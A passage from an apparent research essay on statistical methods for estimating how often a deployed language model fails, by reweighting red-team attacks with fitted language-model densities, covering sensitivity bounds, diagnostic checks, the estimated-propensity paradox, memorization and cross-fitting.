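Partial cancellation may still leave a large bias. Suppose both misfits average zero over deployment failures, have a joint normal distribution, and each have a standard deviation of 2 nats. If they are uncorrelated, the bias factor is 55. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 7.4, the same as the attack model's errors would cause if p were exact. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.5. The traffic model's errors therefore reduce the bias only if the correlation is above 0.5, and the estimate is close to correct only if the two models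 make almost the same errors.

### An interval from an assumed limit on the misfit

An analyst who can't measure the misfit on the failures can still assume a limit for it and work out what follows. This is a sensitivity analysis. Suppose that on every prompt that could cause a failure, q/q̂ lies between 1/Λ and Λ, so that the misfit is at most log Λ nats in either direction. The bias factor then lies in the same range, and

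E[F̂]/Λ ≤ F ≤ Λ · E[F̂]

In the three-prompt example, the expected estimate is 0.4% and the largest error is a factor of 3. With Λ = 3, the interval runs from 0.13% to 1.2%, which includes the true 0.2%. The interval widens quickly as the limit rises. If the estimate is one in 100,000 and the misfit could reach 3 nats, the failure frequency could be anywhere from one in 2 million to one in 5,000. If the traffic model has its own limit, the two limits add in nats, so limits of 3 and 2 nats give an interval that extends a factor of about 150 either side of the estimate.

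Zhao and colleagues developed this kind of analysis for medical and survey data, where the unknown is the chance that a person received a treatment or answered a question. They limit the ratio of the true odds to the fitted odds, which is nearly equal to q/q̂ for events as unlikely as a particular prompt. Their limit can cover errors from fitting the wrong kind of model as well as from missing information, although they note that this makes a suitable limit harder to choose.

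Their method uses normalized weights. To find the highest estimate, the analyst tries each possible threshold, multiplying the weights of all outcomes above it by Λ and dividing the rest by Λ, and keeps the largest result. To find the lowest, the analyst divides the weights above the threshold and multiplies the rest, and keeps the smallest result. In the three-prompt example with Λ = 3, the highest estimate comes from tripling the weights of B and C and cutting A's to a third. The resulting interval, 0.09% to 5.9%, is wider than the plain estimator's because it allows for errors on A as well as on the failures.

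To include sampling error, Zhao and colleagues draw many resamples of the data, find the lowest and highest estimates for each, and take a low percentile of the lowest estimates and a high percentile of the highest. For red-team data, the analyst should resample whole people instead of single attacks. The original procedure also refits the probabilities to every resample, which takes little computation for a simple statistical model but would mean fine-tuning a language model hundreds of times.

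One can also leave out the language model and assume only a limit on how unequal the true selection probabilities are. In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) apply a method of this kind, by Aronow and Lee, to 847 students from Chile's Aymara minority who took a university admission test. These students had a mean score of 502. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take the test, the mean for all Aymara students could be anywhere from 410 to 591.

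Red-teaming is much harder because the probabilities are far more unequal. In the three-prompt example, the largest correct weight is about 1,500 times the smallest. If weights can differ by that much, the red team's raw failure rate of 35% is consistent with a deployment failure rate anywhere from 0.04% to 99.9%. Even an imperfect fitted density is therefore useful, provided the analyst can justify a bound on its errors.

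Knowledge about ordinary traffic can narrow the interval. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) rules out weights that contradict known facts about the population, such as its average age or the response rate to a survey. A developer knows many such facts about its users' messages, including their length and the share on each topic. If the developer in the example knows that A makes up 98.9% of traffic, keeping only the weights that reproduce this share narrows the normalized interval from 0.09–5.9% to 0.17–0.83%.

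Miratrix and colleagues instead narrow the interval by making assumptions about the shape of the outcome distribution. Assuming symmetric test scores reduces the Chilean interval to 426–578. They note that such assumptions are less often available for yes-or-no outcomes, which include most red-teaming grades. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) points out that a limit like Zhao and colleagues' can give a wider interval than the assumption requires, and compares it with an alternative based on the variance of the weights. A limit on the largest error may also be unrealistic for language models, since the error on a single strange prompt can exceed it.

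An analyst with no good reason to choose a particular limit on the misfit can instead report how large the misfit would have to be to change a decision. Zhao and colleagues trace this approach to Cornfield and colleagues' 1959 analysis of smoking and lung cancer. A genetic predisposition could have explained the link without smoking causing cancer only if it were nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, which seemed unlikely.

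Suppose a developer will release a model if its failure frequency is below one in 10,000, and the estimate is one in a million. The decision would be wrong only if the bias factor were below 0.01. If the misfit were the same on every failure, the language model would have to assign each one a probability 100 times too high, an error of 4.6 nats in the opposite direction from its usual error. Missing coverage can also reduce the bias factor to 0.01, even with a perfect fit everywhere else, if 99% of the failures in deployment come from prompts that no red-teamer could have written.

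No finite Λ allows for that, because the misfit on a prompt with q = 0 is minus infinity. The upper end of the interval therefore needs a separate allowance for u, the share of traffic outside the red team's reach:

F ≤ Λ · E[F̂] + u

With an estimate of one in 100,000 and Λ = 3, the upper limit is 3 in 100,000 if coverage is complete. If the red team could not have written 0.1% of ordinary traffic, the limit rises to 103 in 100,000.

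## How large the errors are and how to check for them

The limit Λ in a sensitivity analysis needs to be based on evidence. Researchers have measured the misfit for artificial text whose true probabilities they knew, but nobody can measure it for human attackers because q is unknown.

### A test with known probabilities

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from web pages. They treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on 1 million sentences of this language, drew 500,000 fresh sentences from it, and compared the probability a new model gave each sentence with the true probability.

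The new models gave most of the fresh sentences too low a probability. Any imperfect fit does this on average, but the error was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more useful to know. This is partly because long sentences are rarer and their errors add up over more tokens. But the error on long sentences was larger than the average error per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so an analyst can't estimate the error on a long jailbreak by scaling up the error per token on short prompts.

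After about five passes through the data, the medium-sized model was almost exactly right on its training sentences, even the rare ones. An analyst who checked the fit only on training attacks might therefore find hardly any error.

LeBrun and colleagues also trained medium and large GPT-2 models on 30 million sentences. As training data increased, the misfit fell at first and then leveled off above zero. The medium model's perplexity on fresh text was 25.42 with 1 million training sentences and 21.60 with 30 million, a difference of about 0.16 nats per token. The model trained on 1 million sentences must therefore have been off by at least roughly 0.16 nats per token on average, which is a factor of about 26 in the probability of a 20-token sentence.

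Someone fitting q̂ would normally start from a pretrained model. In an appendix, LeBrun and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 models on the same 1 million sentences. These models reached a perplexity of about 21, so pretraining seems to have made up for much of the missing data. They still underestimated the probability of most fresh sentences, with larger underestimates for rarer ones.

The model had assigned the missing probability to malformed text. LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model trained on 30 million sentences overestimated the probability of sentences with enough edits, and also of random strings of tokens.

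### What this implies for unusual attacks

The fitted model will probably give too low a probability to an unusual attack that a red-teamer wrote, as it would to a rare genuine sentence, so a failure on that attack will count for too much. The more unusual the attack, the larger this error is likely to be.

The traffic model may push the estimate in the same direction. Relative to ordinary traffic, a strange jailbreak that almost no user would send is more like an edited sentence than a genuine one, so p̂ may be too high. The weight would then be too large for two reasons. The analogy is loose, however, because random edits produce broken text and most attacks are fluent.

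The fitted density q̂ may instead be too high for prompts that a red team would hardly ever write, which can hide a gap in the team's coverage.

Red-team datasets are also far smaller than the ones in this experiment. Anthropic's 38,961 attacks are about a 26th of the 1 million sentences. LeBrun and colleagues' sentences were also independent draws, while Anthropic's attacks came from 324 people who often repeated themselves. The repetition might also worsen the fit by making the prompts more predictable. When LeBrun and colleagues changed the temperature of the source model, the new models fitted its more predictable versions less well, though templates don't make prompts predictable in the same way that a lower temperature does.

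There are other reasons to expect larger errors on real attacks. The source and most of the new models had the same design, which should have made the imitation easier. LeBrun and colleagues also note that their artificial language probably has less structure than human language.

### Later tests with other sources

In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) avoided the shared design by generating text from a grammar. They derived its 2.5 million rules, each with a known probability, from a collection of books. A small GPT-2-style model trained on 7.5 million of the generated sentences had a perplexity of 192.8, compared with a best possible value of 183.1.

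This fit is much better, and it used nearly 200 times as many examples as Anthropic's dataset contains. The remaining gap is about 0.05 nats per token, but over 50 tokens it would add up to 2.6 nats, a factor of 13 in the prompt's probability. The rank correlation between the model's token probabilities and the true ones was 0.984, so a model can rank tokens almost perfectly by likelihood and still give a whole prompt a probability that is wrong by a factor of ten.

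*Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler language, the numbers from zero to two million written out in words. Small models trained on a tenth of the numbers learned a distribution well if the wording gave clues to the probabilities. The estimated KL divergence was 0.004 nats when all numbers were equally likely and 0.03 nats when larger numbers were steadily more likely.

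When a number's probability depended on its remainder after division by 3, which is not apparent from its wording, the models gave all the numbers about the same probability. By the formula Ranga and colleagues used, a third of the numbers got about half their true probability and another third got about 7.5 times theirs. Red-teamers also choose prompts by meaning, such as by avoiding questions they expect the model to refuse. A large pretrained model has learned far more about meaning than these small ones, so it should do better, but nobody has measured how much better it does on attacks.

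Ranga and colleagues also found that the models gave too much probability to short numbers, such as "one", that often occur inside longer ones. Attack data could produce the same error. If many role-play prompts contain the words "how to pick locks", a fitted model may overestimate how often red-teamers send those words alone.

### Evidence from larger models

All of these tests used small models. For larger ones the evidence is less direct, because it comes from human text with unknown probabilities.

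In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They call a model calibrated if its entropy, which is its average loss on its own output, equals its average loss on human text. A model that matched human writers exactly would be calibrated. The researchers gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a computer program and had it write the rest. As the models wrote more, the entropy of their output rose further above their loss on human text, which stayed level or fell slightly.

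According to the trend Cao and colleagues fitted, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the calibration error by about 11% on prose and by about half on code. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to make q̂ equal to q.

These results do not measure how badly a model fits a human attack, because the gap grows as the model continues from its own mistakes, whereas scoring an attack uses only what the person wrote as context. Perfect calibration would not prove a good fit either. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have equal loss on its own text and on human text, but would be useless as a density. Cao and colleagues also found that lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the loss on human text. Doing this to q̂ would therefore make it calibrated in their sense but less accurate.

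Training can improve calibration in a narrower sense. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 assistants to produce random numbers from a distribution named in the prompt. On kinds of distribution absent from the training data, the error in the models' samples fell by a median factor of two to four. One version of the training used only sampled numbers and the ordinary next-token loss, which is how an analyst would fit q̂ to attacks. It worked about as well as a version that used the exact target probabilities.

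So ordinary training can teach a model a simple distribution if samples are plentiful. But Baldelli and colleagues could generate unlimited samples because they knew the target distribution, and an analyst of human attacks doesn't. The training also only slightly improved the probabilities the model assigned to human text. For the largest Qwen model they tested, perplexity on a broad collection of text fell from 9.77 to 9.54, which raises the log probability of a 50-token passage by about 1.2 nats on average.

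Message and conversation lengths give a more concrete example of misfit. Tennenholtz and colleagues fine-tuned a user simulator on WildChat without labels or instructions. Its messages averaged 85.6 words, against 113.3 for real users, and its conversations averaged 3.55 turns, against 4.31. Some of the difference may come from the assistant in these simulations, which was also a model, trained to imitate WildChat's assistants.

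Suppose that the simulator's only error is in message length, and that people and the simulator each have a constant chance of stopping after every word. With these averages, q/q̂ would be 0.8 for a 20-word message, 3.2 for 500 words and 13.5 for 1,000 words. An attacker model with the same error would give long jailbreaks too much weight, unless the traffic model also underestimated their probability.

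Tennenholtz and colleagues got closer to the real length, at 109.5 words, by having the simulator describe the user's current state before writing each message. But this makes scoring harder, because the probability of a message is then a sum over every possible description.

The error can also change with the assistant. In a separate test on shopping conversations, a simulator of this second kind wrote 14.1 words per message to a very terse assistant that was not in its training data, while people wrote 11.7. It wrote 11.2 words per message to a wordy one, while people wrote 12.0. A density fitted to attacks on one model may similarly give the wrong probabilities for people's follow-up messages to another.

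### Repeating the test with an attacker model

None of these figures gives Λ for a particular red team, but an analyst can repeat LeBrun and colleagues' experiment on text that resembles the team's attacks. The analyst uses the fitted attacker model as the source, generates as many synthetic attacks from it as the red team wrote, and fits a second model to them in the same way. The analyst then scores a fresh batch of synthetic attacks with both models. Because the source's probabilities are exact, the difference between an attack's two log-probabilities is the second model's true misfit on that attack. Grouping the attacks by their true probability shows how quickly the misfit grows as attacks become rarer.

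The same setup can test the whole estimate. The traffic model is used as the deployment distribution, and some property of a prompt, such as mentioning a certain chemical, is used in place of failure. The analyst measures how often the property occurs in text from the traffic model, then estimates that frequency from the synthetic attacks and the second model's probabilities. Repeating this many times gives the bias factor for the simulation.

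The result will probably be too optimistic. If the attacker model failed to learn one of the red team's habits, that habit is missing from the synthetic attacks, so the second model can't get it wrong. Synthetic attacks are also independent draws, unlike the real ones. And if both models start from the same base model, the second is already close to the first before it is fitted.

Using a different base model for the source would make the test harder. LeBrun and colleagues did something similar when they trained a new model from scratch on text from a pretrained source, and the new model again underestimated the probability of most sentences. A large misfit in this test is a good reason to distrust the real estimate, but a small one shows only that the fitting method works on easier data.

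### The mean weight

The mean weight over all the red team's attempts should be 1, because Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. This check can miss a wrong weight on a rare jailbreak, and the mean can be far from 1 even when the probabilities are correct.

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* evaluates a rule that picks products at random, using records from an ad system that logged the exact probability of every choice it made. The mean weight was 0.982 for ads with one product and 0.931 for ads with two, and neither 99% confidence interval included the true mean of 1. The true mean depends partly on rare choices with very large weights, and even hundreds of millions of ads contained too few of them.

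A red team's weights would usually be more extreme than this. Suppose only one attack in 10,000 is the everyday request A, which makes up 98.9% of ordinary traffic. Its correct weight is 9,890. About 90% of exercises with 1,000 attempts would not include A, and their mean weight would be around 0.01. If A appeared once, the mean would jump to about 9.9. So even if the densities were exactly right, almost no exercise would give a mean near 1.

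A more sensitive version of this check replaces the traffic model with a distribution closer to the red team's. The mean ratio should be 1 for any numerator distribution that the red team covers, so the analyst can fit a second model r to the attacks and average r(x)/q̂(x) over held-out attacks. A mean clearly different from 1 is then evidence against q̂ alone, but the test can't detect an error that r and q̂ share.

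Some densities pass the original test automatically. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) considers a recommender system that chose items partly using user information missing from its records. The paper proves that if an analyst estimates the system's probabilities by counting how often it chose each item, the expected mean weight is 1 for any new rule. The resulting estimate of the new rule's performance can still be badly biased. In a simulation with 2 million records, the estimate was often higher for the worse of two items.

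The equivalent in red-teaming is a density that describes a prompt's topic but not its wording. In the three-prompt example, suppose an analyst treats B and C as one topic, which accounts for 1.1% of traffic and 80% of attacks. The topic's weight is then 0.01375, and A's weight is still 4.945. The mean weight is exactly 1, but the estimated failure frequency is 0.48% instead of 0.2%, because red-teamers choose the jailbreak C much more often within the topic than users do. A language model that has learned a red team's topics better than its wording could cause a similar error.

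### Comparing predicted and known frequencies

Another check is to estimate something whose frequency in deployment is already known. *The Privacy-Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (2026) describes a version of this check for advertising records. After weighting the occasions when users saw a particular ad, the researchers compare the average of each recorded feature with its average across everyone who could have seen that ad. If the probabilities are right, the two averages should be close.

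A developer can do the same with the share of prompts that contain computer code or are in Spanish. A better choice is a failure common enough to measure directly. For example, in the GPT-5.4 traffic that Williams and colleagues examined, the model produced sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 turns. If reweighted attacks on that model gave an estimate of 330 per 100,000, the bias factor for that failure would be about 3.

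A developer can also test the weights on a real attack instead of an ordinary prompt by searching its traffic for the fixed wording of a well-known jailbreak template. The number of matches gives the template's true frequency, and the weighted attacks should give the same frequency.

An accurate estimate for one event does not guarantee an accurate estimate for another. In the three-prompt example with fitted probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the method correctly estimates B's share of traffic as 1% but counts failures on C three times as often as it should. Errors in p̂ and q̂ could also cancel for the test event but not for the failure of interest. A jailbreak common enough to count in traffic may also be common in the training data, and the models fit common prompts best.

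The analyst can make a similar comparison using token probabilities, without any traffic. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) recommends grouping an experiment's records by the stated probability of treatment and checking how often treatment happened in each group. For q̂, the analyst could collect the places in held-out attacks where the model gave some token a probability of about 0.2, and check whether the attacker wrote that token about 20% of the time. Distinguishing 0.19 from 0.20 at two standard errors takes about 6,400 independent cases, which is feasible for common words but not for phrases peculiar to one jailbreak.

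The paper warns that its check can reveal severe errors but can't confirm that the probabilities are right. The warning applies even more to text. A model that ignored the context and always used each token's overall frequency as its probability would pass, although its probabilities for whole prompts would be useless.

### Telling generated attacks from human ones

A classifier can search for differences between generated and human attacks that the analyst did not think to test. The analyst generates attacks from the fitted model at temperature 1, without filters, mixes them with an equal number of held-out human attacks, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The analyst should train and test the classifier on attacks from different people, or it may learn to recognize individuals.

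An ideal classifier would also measure the misfit. For a prompt x, it would give the probability that a human wrote it as

D(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + q̂(x))

so log(D/(1 − D)) equals log(q/q̂). If the red team writes C 30% of the time and the fitted model generates it 10% of the time, the ideal classifier says there is a 75% chance that a copy of C is human, which corresponds to a misfit of 1.1 nats.

A real classifier is less reliable, especially for large misfits. A misfit of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.99995, and a classifier trained on a few thousand attacks can't distinguish that from 0.999, which corresponds to 7 nats. If the classifier does no better than chance, it may be too weak to detect the differences.

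Even an ideal classifier would be unlikely to detect an error on a rare attack. Suppose C makes up one attack in 1,000, the fitted model generates it a tenth as often, and the other probabilities are nearly right. The best possible accuracy is then about 50.05%, so the test would almost certainly miss the error, even though each failure on C would count ten times too much.

The classifier can also detect differences that don't affect the estimate. If people often leave out the final period and the model usually includes it, the classifier will use that difference to tell their prompts apart. But the error would cancel in the importance weight if the traffic model had the same fault. A simple comparison of lengths, topics and templates, like Tennenholtz and colleagues' comparison of word counts, can help the analyst work out which differences the classifier is using.

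### Effective sample size and the largest weights

The remaining checks look at the weights themselves. Effective sample size measures how many equally weighted observations would be about as informative as the unequally weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²

For a failure frequency, the relevant weights are those of the failures. The three-prompt example has 50 failures on B with a weight of 0.020 each and 300 on C with a weight of 0.0033 each, so the 350 failures have an effective sample size of about 171. Random misfit makes the weights more unequal. Normally distributed misfit with a standard deviation of 1 nat should reduce the effective sample size to about 63, and a standard deviation of 2 nats should reduce it to about 3. In practice, the calculated figure could be misleadingly high, because a small sample may not include any of the largest weights.

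A low effective sample size means that a few prompts determine the estimate. Their weights may still be correct, since correct weights can be very unequal. The estimate can also be wrong when the effective sample size is high. If q̂ were 1,000 times too small for every failure, the estimate would be 1,000 times too high, but the effective sample size would still be 171. The formula for effective sample size also leaves out prompts that the red team never wrote.

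An analyst should read the failures with the largest weights. Some may have an obvious problem, such as unusual tokenization or text that was cut off for only one of the two models. Others may be prompts that hardly any user would send, which would suggest that p̂ is too high or q̂ too low. Recalculating the estimate with each of these prompts left out in turn, and then with each prolific attacker left out in turn, shows how much the estimate depends on any one prompt or attacker.

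If a few weights dominate, it may be better to narrow the question. In the advertising records, the largest inverse probability for ads with six products was about 2 × 10¹⁵, from an estimated 130 million ads. The researchers therefore compared learning methods only on ads with one product. A red-team analyst could similarly estimate the failure frequency for short opening messages only.

Failures whose weights are too small barely affect the estimate, and an analyst who reads only the largest weights will miss them. The analyst should also look through the low-weight failures for prompts that an ordinary user might send, and search for similar prompts in real traffic.

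## Why an estimated density can beat the true one, and whether that helps here

In several settings, weights computed from an estimated sampling probability give more accurate results than weights computed from the true one. This is the strongest theoretical argument for using a fitted density, because if it also held for red-team prompts, not knowing the true q would be no loss. The checks so far have treated the true q as the ideal and measured how far q̂ falls short of it.

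### Estimating a probability that is already known

*Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) begins with a simple case. A researcher wants the average of a quantity Y but observes it for only part of the sample. Each person has a known probability of 1/2 of being observed, so the standard estimate gives every observed value a weight of 2. The alternative replaces 1/2 with the share of the sample that the researcher actually observed.

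Suppose Y is 1 for everyone and the researcher happens to observe 54 people out of 100. With the true probability of 1/2, the estimate is 54 × 2/100 = 1.08. With the estimated probability of 0.54, it is exactly 1. The true probability is right on average over many surveys, but in this one slightly more people responded than expected, and only the estimated probability corrects for that.

Hirano and colleagues also let the researcher estimate the response share separately for two groups, defined by a yes-or-no characteristic X. Multiplied by the sample size, the large-sample variances differ by

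variance with true weights − variance with estimated weights = E[E(Y|X)²]

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so the true weights are never better than the estimated ones, and they are worse unless the average of Y is zero in both groups. The estimated weights also reach the lowest large-sample variance possible in this problem. The paper proves a similar result for continuous characteristics, such as age or income.

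The finding predates 2003. *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (Su, Mou and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by Rosenbaum and Rubin in the 1980s and calls it an apparent "paradox". Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007), in *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler*, proved a version for importance sampling. When the samples come from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, fitting those parameters to the samples by maximum likelihood gives a large-sample variance no higher than using their true values. Fine-tuning a language model on attacks is also a maximum-likelihood fit, so this theorem comes closest to the proposal.

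### How the correction works

In *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, Zhou and colleagues explain the mechanism with a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives a reward. The three-prompt world has the same structure. The red team chooses a prompt, and the reward is the grade y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

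Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts and by chance uses C 330 times instead of the expected 300. If we weight failures using the true probability of 0.3, C contributes 0.11% to the estimated failure frequency instead of the correct 0.10%. Using the observed share of 0.33 gives each failure on C a slightly smaller weight, which makes the contribution exactly 0.10%.

Zhou and colleagues show that an estimate with counted probabilities equals a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a prediction of the outcome and then uses weights to correct the prediction's errors:

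F̂ = Σ p(x) f̂(x) + (1/n) Σ (p(xᵢ)/q̂(xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))

Here f̂(x) is the average grade on prompt x in the data, and q̂(x) is the share of attempts that used x. For each prompt, the differences between its grades and their average add up to zero, so the second sum is zero. Once every prompt has appeared, that leaves Σ p(x) f̂(x), which doesn't depend on q or on how often the red team used each prompt.

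This works only because p is known. C's share in deployment is 0.001, so the analyst can use that in place of the share C happened to have in the red team's data. If p̂ is wrong for C, C's contribution to the estimate is wrong by the same factor.

The gain is also modest in this example, with the standard error falling from 7.0% of the true value to 6.7%. Estimating the probabilities by counting removes only the chance variation in which prompts the red team wrote, and most of the noise comes from the grades on B, which fails one time in ten. If the analyst ran every prompt often enough to know f exactly, the standard error would be 1.8% with the true probabilities and zero with the estimated ones.

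### Experiments with simulated agents

Hanna and colleagues tested the idea on sequences of decisions. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 16 squares, choosing one of four directions at each step. The researchers estimated the probability of each choice by counting how often the agent chose each direction in each square. Over 100 trials, the estimated probabilities gave lower squared error than the true ones for all three kinds of importance sampling they compared.

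The choice of data for estimating the probabilities was crucial. When Hanna and colleagues used a second, independent set of runs, the error was high in small samples and only approached that of the true probabilities as the data grew. Pooling both sets also did worse than using the original set alone. An independent set can't correct for chance variation in the original set, and it adds chance errors of its own. In the three-prompt example, suppose a second exercise of 1,000 attempts happened to use C 280 times. Weighting the first exercise by the shares from the second would make C's contribution 18% too high, whereas the true probabilities would make it 10% too high.

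Another experiment used a five-step task with two actions at each step. When the fit conditioned on everything the agent had done so far, the squared error eventually fell to about 10⁻³¹, effectively zero. But the reward depended only on the sequence of actions, and there were only 32 possible sequences. With small and medium samples, only the simplest fit, which conditioned on the agent's current position alone, did better than using the true probabilities.

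The most relevant experiments used neural networks because counting was impossible. Hanna and colleagues recorded 400 runs of a simulated robot, fitted networks of several sizes to its movements, and repeated this 200 times. Using probabilities from the network with the best held-out loss gave lower squared error than using the true probabilities on both robots they tried, though the difference on one was not statistically significant. The conditions were favorable because the robots' true controllers were small neural networks, so the fitted networks were nearly the right kind of model.

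### More context lowers variance and raises bias

Zhou and colleagues worked out why conditioning on more history can help even when the agent ignores that history. A richer fit corrects for more kinds of chance imbalance, such as an agent that happened to turn left unusually often after a particular earlier move. For outcomes no larger than 1, they split the mean squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = Vₖ/n + a remainder of order (k + 1) C^(2T)/(n^1.5 ε²)

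Here k is the number of earlier steps that the fit conditions on, T is the length of the sequence, ε is the smallest probability the fitted model may give to any choice, and C is a limit on the ratio of the new rule's probability to the fitted one. Vₖ never rises as k grows. The bound on the remainder, which includes the bias, grows with k but shrinks faster than Vₖ/n as data accumulate. So conditioning on more steps helps in large samples and can hurt in small ones, particularly for long sequences. The paper's simulations of a pole balancing on a cart showed both effects.

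For text, there is little context left to add. A language model already conditions on every earlier token, which is necessary because what an attacker types next depends on all of them. An analyst could also condition on who wrote the attack, but this should not help. In the bandit problem, extra context helps only if it affects the reward, and the tested model's response depends on the text rather than on its author. Conditioning on the author could even do harm, because each attacker would then have to cover every failure individually, instead of the attackers covering them collectively.

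### Testing the assumptions on prompts

The theorems assume that the fitted family of distributions contains the true one. In a simulation by Su and colleagues, the true log odds of treatment differed from the fitted family by a constant 0.1, enough to turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.475. The estimates had large biases, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. A misfit of 1 nat on a prompt is a much larger error. Zhou and colleagues relax the assumption for models that become more flexible as the data grow, but they still need the error to shrink toward zero fast enough, and in the tests on artificial languages the error leveled off above zero.

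Even with the right family, a model can have too many parameters for the estimated probabilities to beat the true ones. Su and colleagues proved that for logistic regression with d characteristics, they do so only if the sample size is at least of order d². A correction for the leading bias reduces this to d^1.5. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's 38,961 attacks would allow about 200 parameters under the first rule and 1,150 under the second, while UserLM-8b has 8 billion. The comparison is rough because pretraining and early stopping keep a language model from making full use of its parameters, but nobody has shown that this restricts the model enough to meet such limits. The proofs also require a single best setting of the parameters, whereas a large neural network has many settings that give identical probabilities.

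The lower limit ε also makes the bound on the remainder too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some token always has a probability of 1 in 100,000 or less, so 1/ε² is at least 10¹⁰. Even if C is 1, the most favorable value possible, and k is 0, the bound for 38,961 attacks is about 1,300, before multiplying by an unknown constant. A failure frequency can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a small error, although the actual error may be far below the bound.

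Coverage is harder to satisfy with the counting version. Ordinary importance sampling requires only that the red team could have written each failing prompt, but the counting version requires each one to appear in the data. Hanna and colleagues note that it is biased if any possible sequence is missing. In the grid, every square and direction came up repeatedly, but in a set of human attacks, nearly every possible prompt is missing and most of those present occur once.

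An estimated density can also beat the true one when no point repeats. Delyon and Portier (2014), in *Integral approximation by kernel smoothing*, studied points drawn from a continuous distribution. They estimated the density at each point from how many other points lay nearby, and under suitable conditions the error shrank faster than it did with the true density. The estimate helps because it gives an isolated point more weight, so that the point also represents the empty region around it.

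To apply this to prompts, an analyst would need a distance measure under which nearby prompts have similar values of p(x) f(x). But changing one word of a jailbreak can stop it from working, and adding a misspelling can make it thousands of times rarer among users. Delyon and Portier's basic result also requires the density to have more derivatives than the space has dimensions, and to stay above a positive level wherever the function is not zero. Researchers commonly represent text as points in a space of several hundred dimensions, where neither condition is plausible. A language model shares information between similar prompts, so it may provide some of the benefit, but no theorem covers that case.

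### What happens if the model memorizes the attacks

Maximum likelihood on its own rewards memorization. If the red team wrote n distinct prompts, the distribution that makes them most probable gives each a probability of 1/n and everything else zero. Putting this into the estimator gives

F̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/(1/n) = Σ p(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

This is the chance that an ordinary user sends one of these exact strings and the model fails on it, the same weak lower bound on F as for a red team that types the same n attacks every time. Repeated prompts don't change this. If x appears c times, its fitted probability is c/n, so each copy gets a weight of n p(x)/c, and together the copies contribute p(x) f(x), the same as if x appeared once.

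For independent attacks, the average of this sum over repetitions of the exercise is

E[F̂] = Σ p(x) f(x) · (1 − (1 − q(x))ⁿ)

The last factor is the chance that at least one of the n attacks is x. In the three-prompt example, after 1,000 attempts, this chance is practically 1 for every prompt, so the estimate is right, but for real prompts it is nearly always close to zero.

Suppose the true failure frequency is one in 100,000, spread evenly over 10¹² different prompts on which the model always fails. If the red team finds 500 of them, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is two billion times too low.

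The bound can be useful for jailbreaks that people copy word for word. If three in every million user messages are exact copies of one known jailbreak, and it works half the time, the failure frequency is at least 1.5 in a million. But a developer can compute this bound by searching its traffic for the string, without fitting a density. If the developer uses a fitted p̂ instead of a count, the sum is a lower bound only if p̂ doesn't overstate the probabilities of those strings.

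In practice, fine-tuning stops somewhere between the pretrained model and full memorization, and the stopping point strongly affects the weights. A 50-token attack might have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵ before fine-tuning and 1/38,961 once the model has memorized it, which would reduce its weight by a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

Hanna and colleagues saw a mild form of this with their simulated robots. Early in training, the fitted network gave the recorded movements too little probability, so the estimates were too high. As training continued, the weights shrank and the estimates became too low. The estimate must have been almost exactly right at some point in between, and the squared error was smallest near there, slightly before the held-out loss indicated overfitting. But the researchers found no better way to locate that point than to stop at the lowest held-out loss. An analyst of red-team data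 could similarly get almost any failure frequency by trying different stopping points, and would have no way to recognize the correct one.

### Cross-fitting

Analysts usually guard against memorization with the method described earlier, dividing the data into parts and scoring each part with a model trained only on the others. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) calls this cross-fitting. In one of the paper's simulations, using the same data to fit the model and compute the estimate produced a marked bias. Splitting the data in half, using one half to fit the model and the other to compute the estimate, and then swapping their roles removed the bias without noticeably widening the spread of the estimates.

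*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) attributes the bias to a link between the model's errors and the data it is scoring. A flexible model's errors on its training data understate its errors elsewhere. Limiting the fitted model's complexity can sometimes make it unnecessary to split the data, but *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) points out that such limits may rule out flexible machine-learning methods, of which a language model is an extreme example.

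Cross-fitting can keep much of the benefit of an estimated density, unlike a fit to a separate exercise. Suppose again that C makes up 330 of 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over ten parts. C's share is then 33% both in each part and in the other nine combined, so the two shares cancel and C's contribution is correct. If one part has too many copies of C, the other nine have too few, and rotating through all ten roughly evens out the errors.

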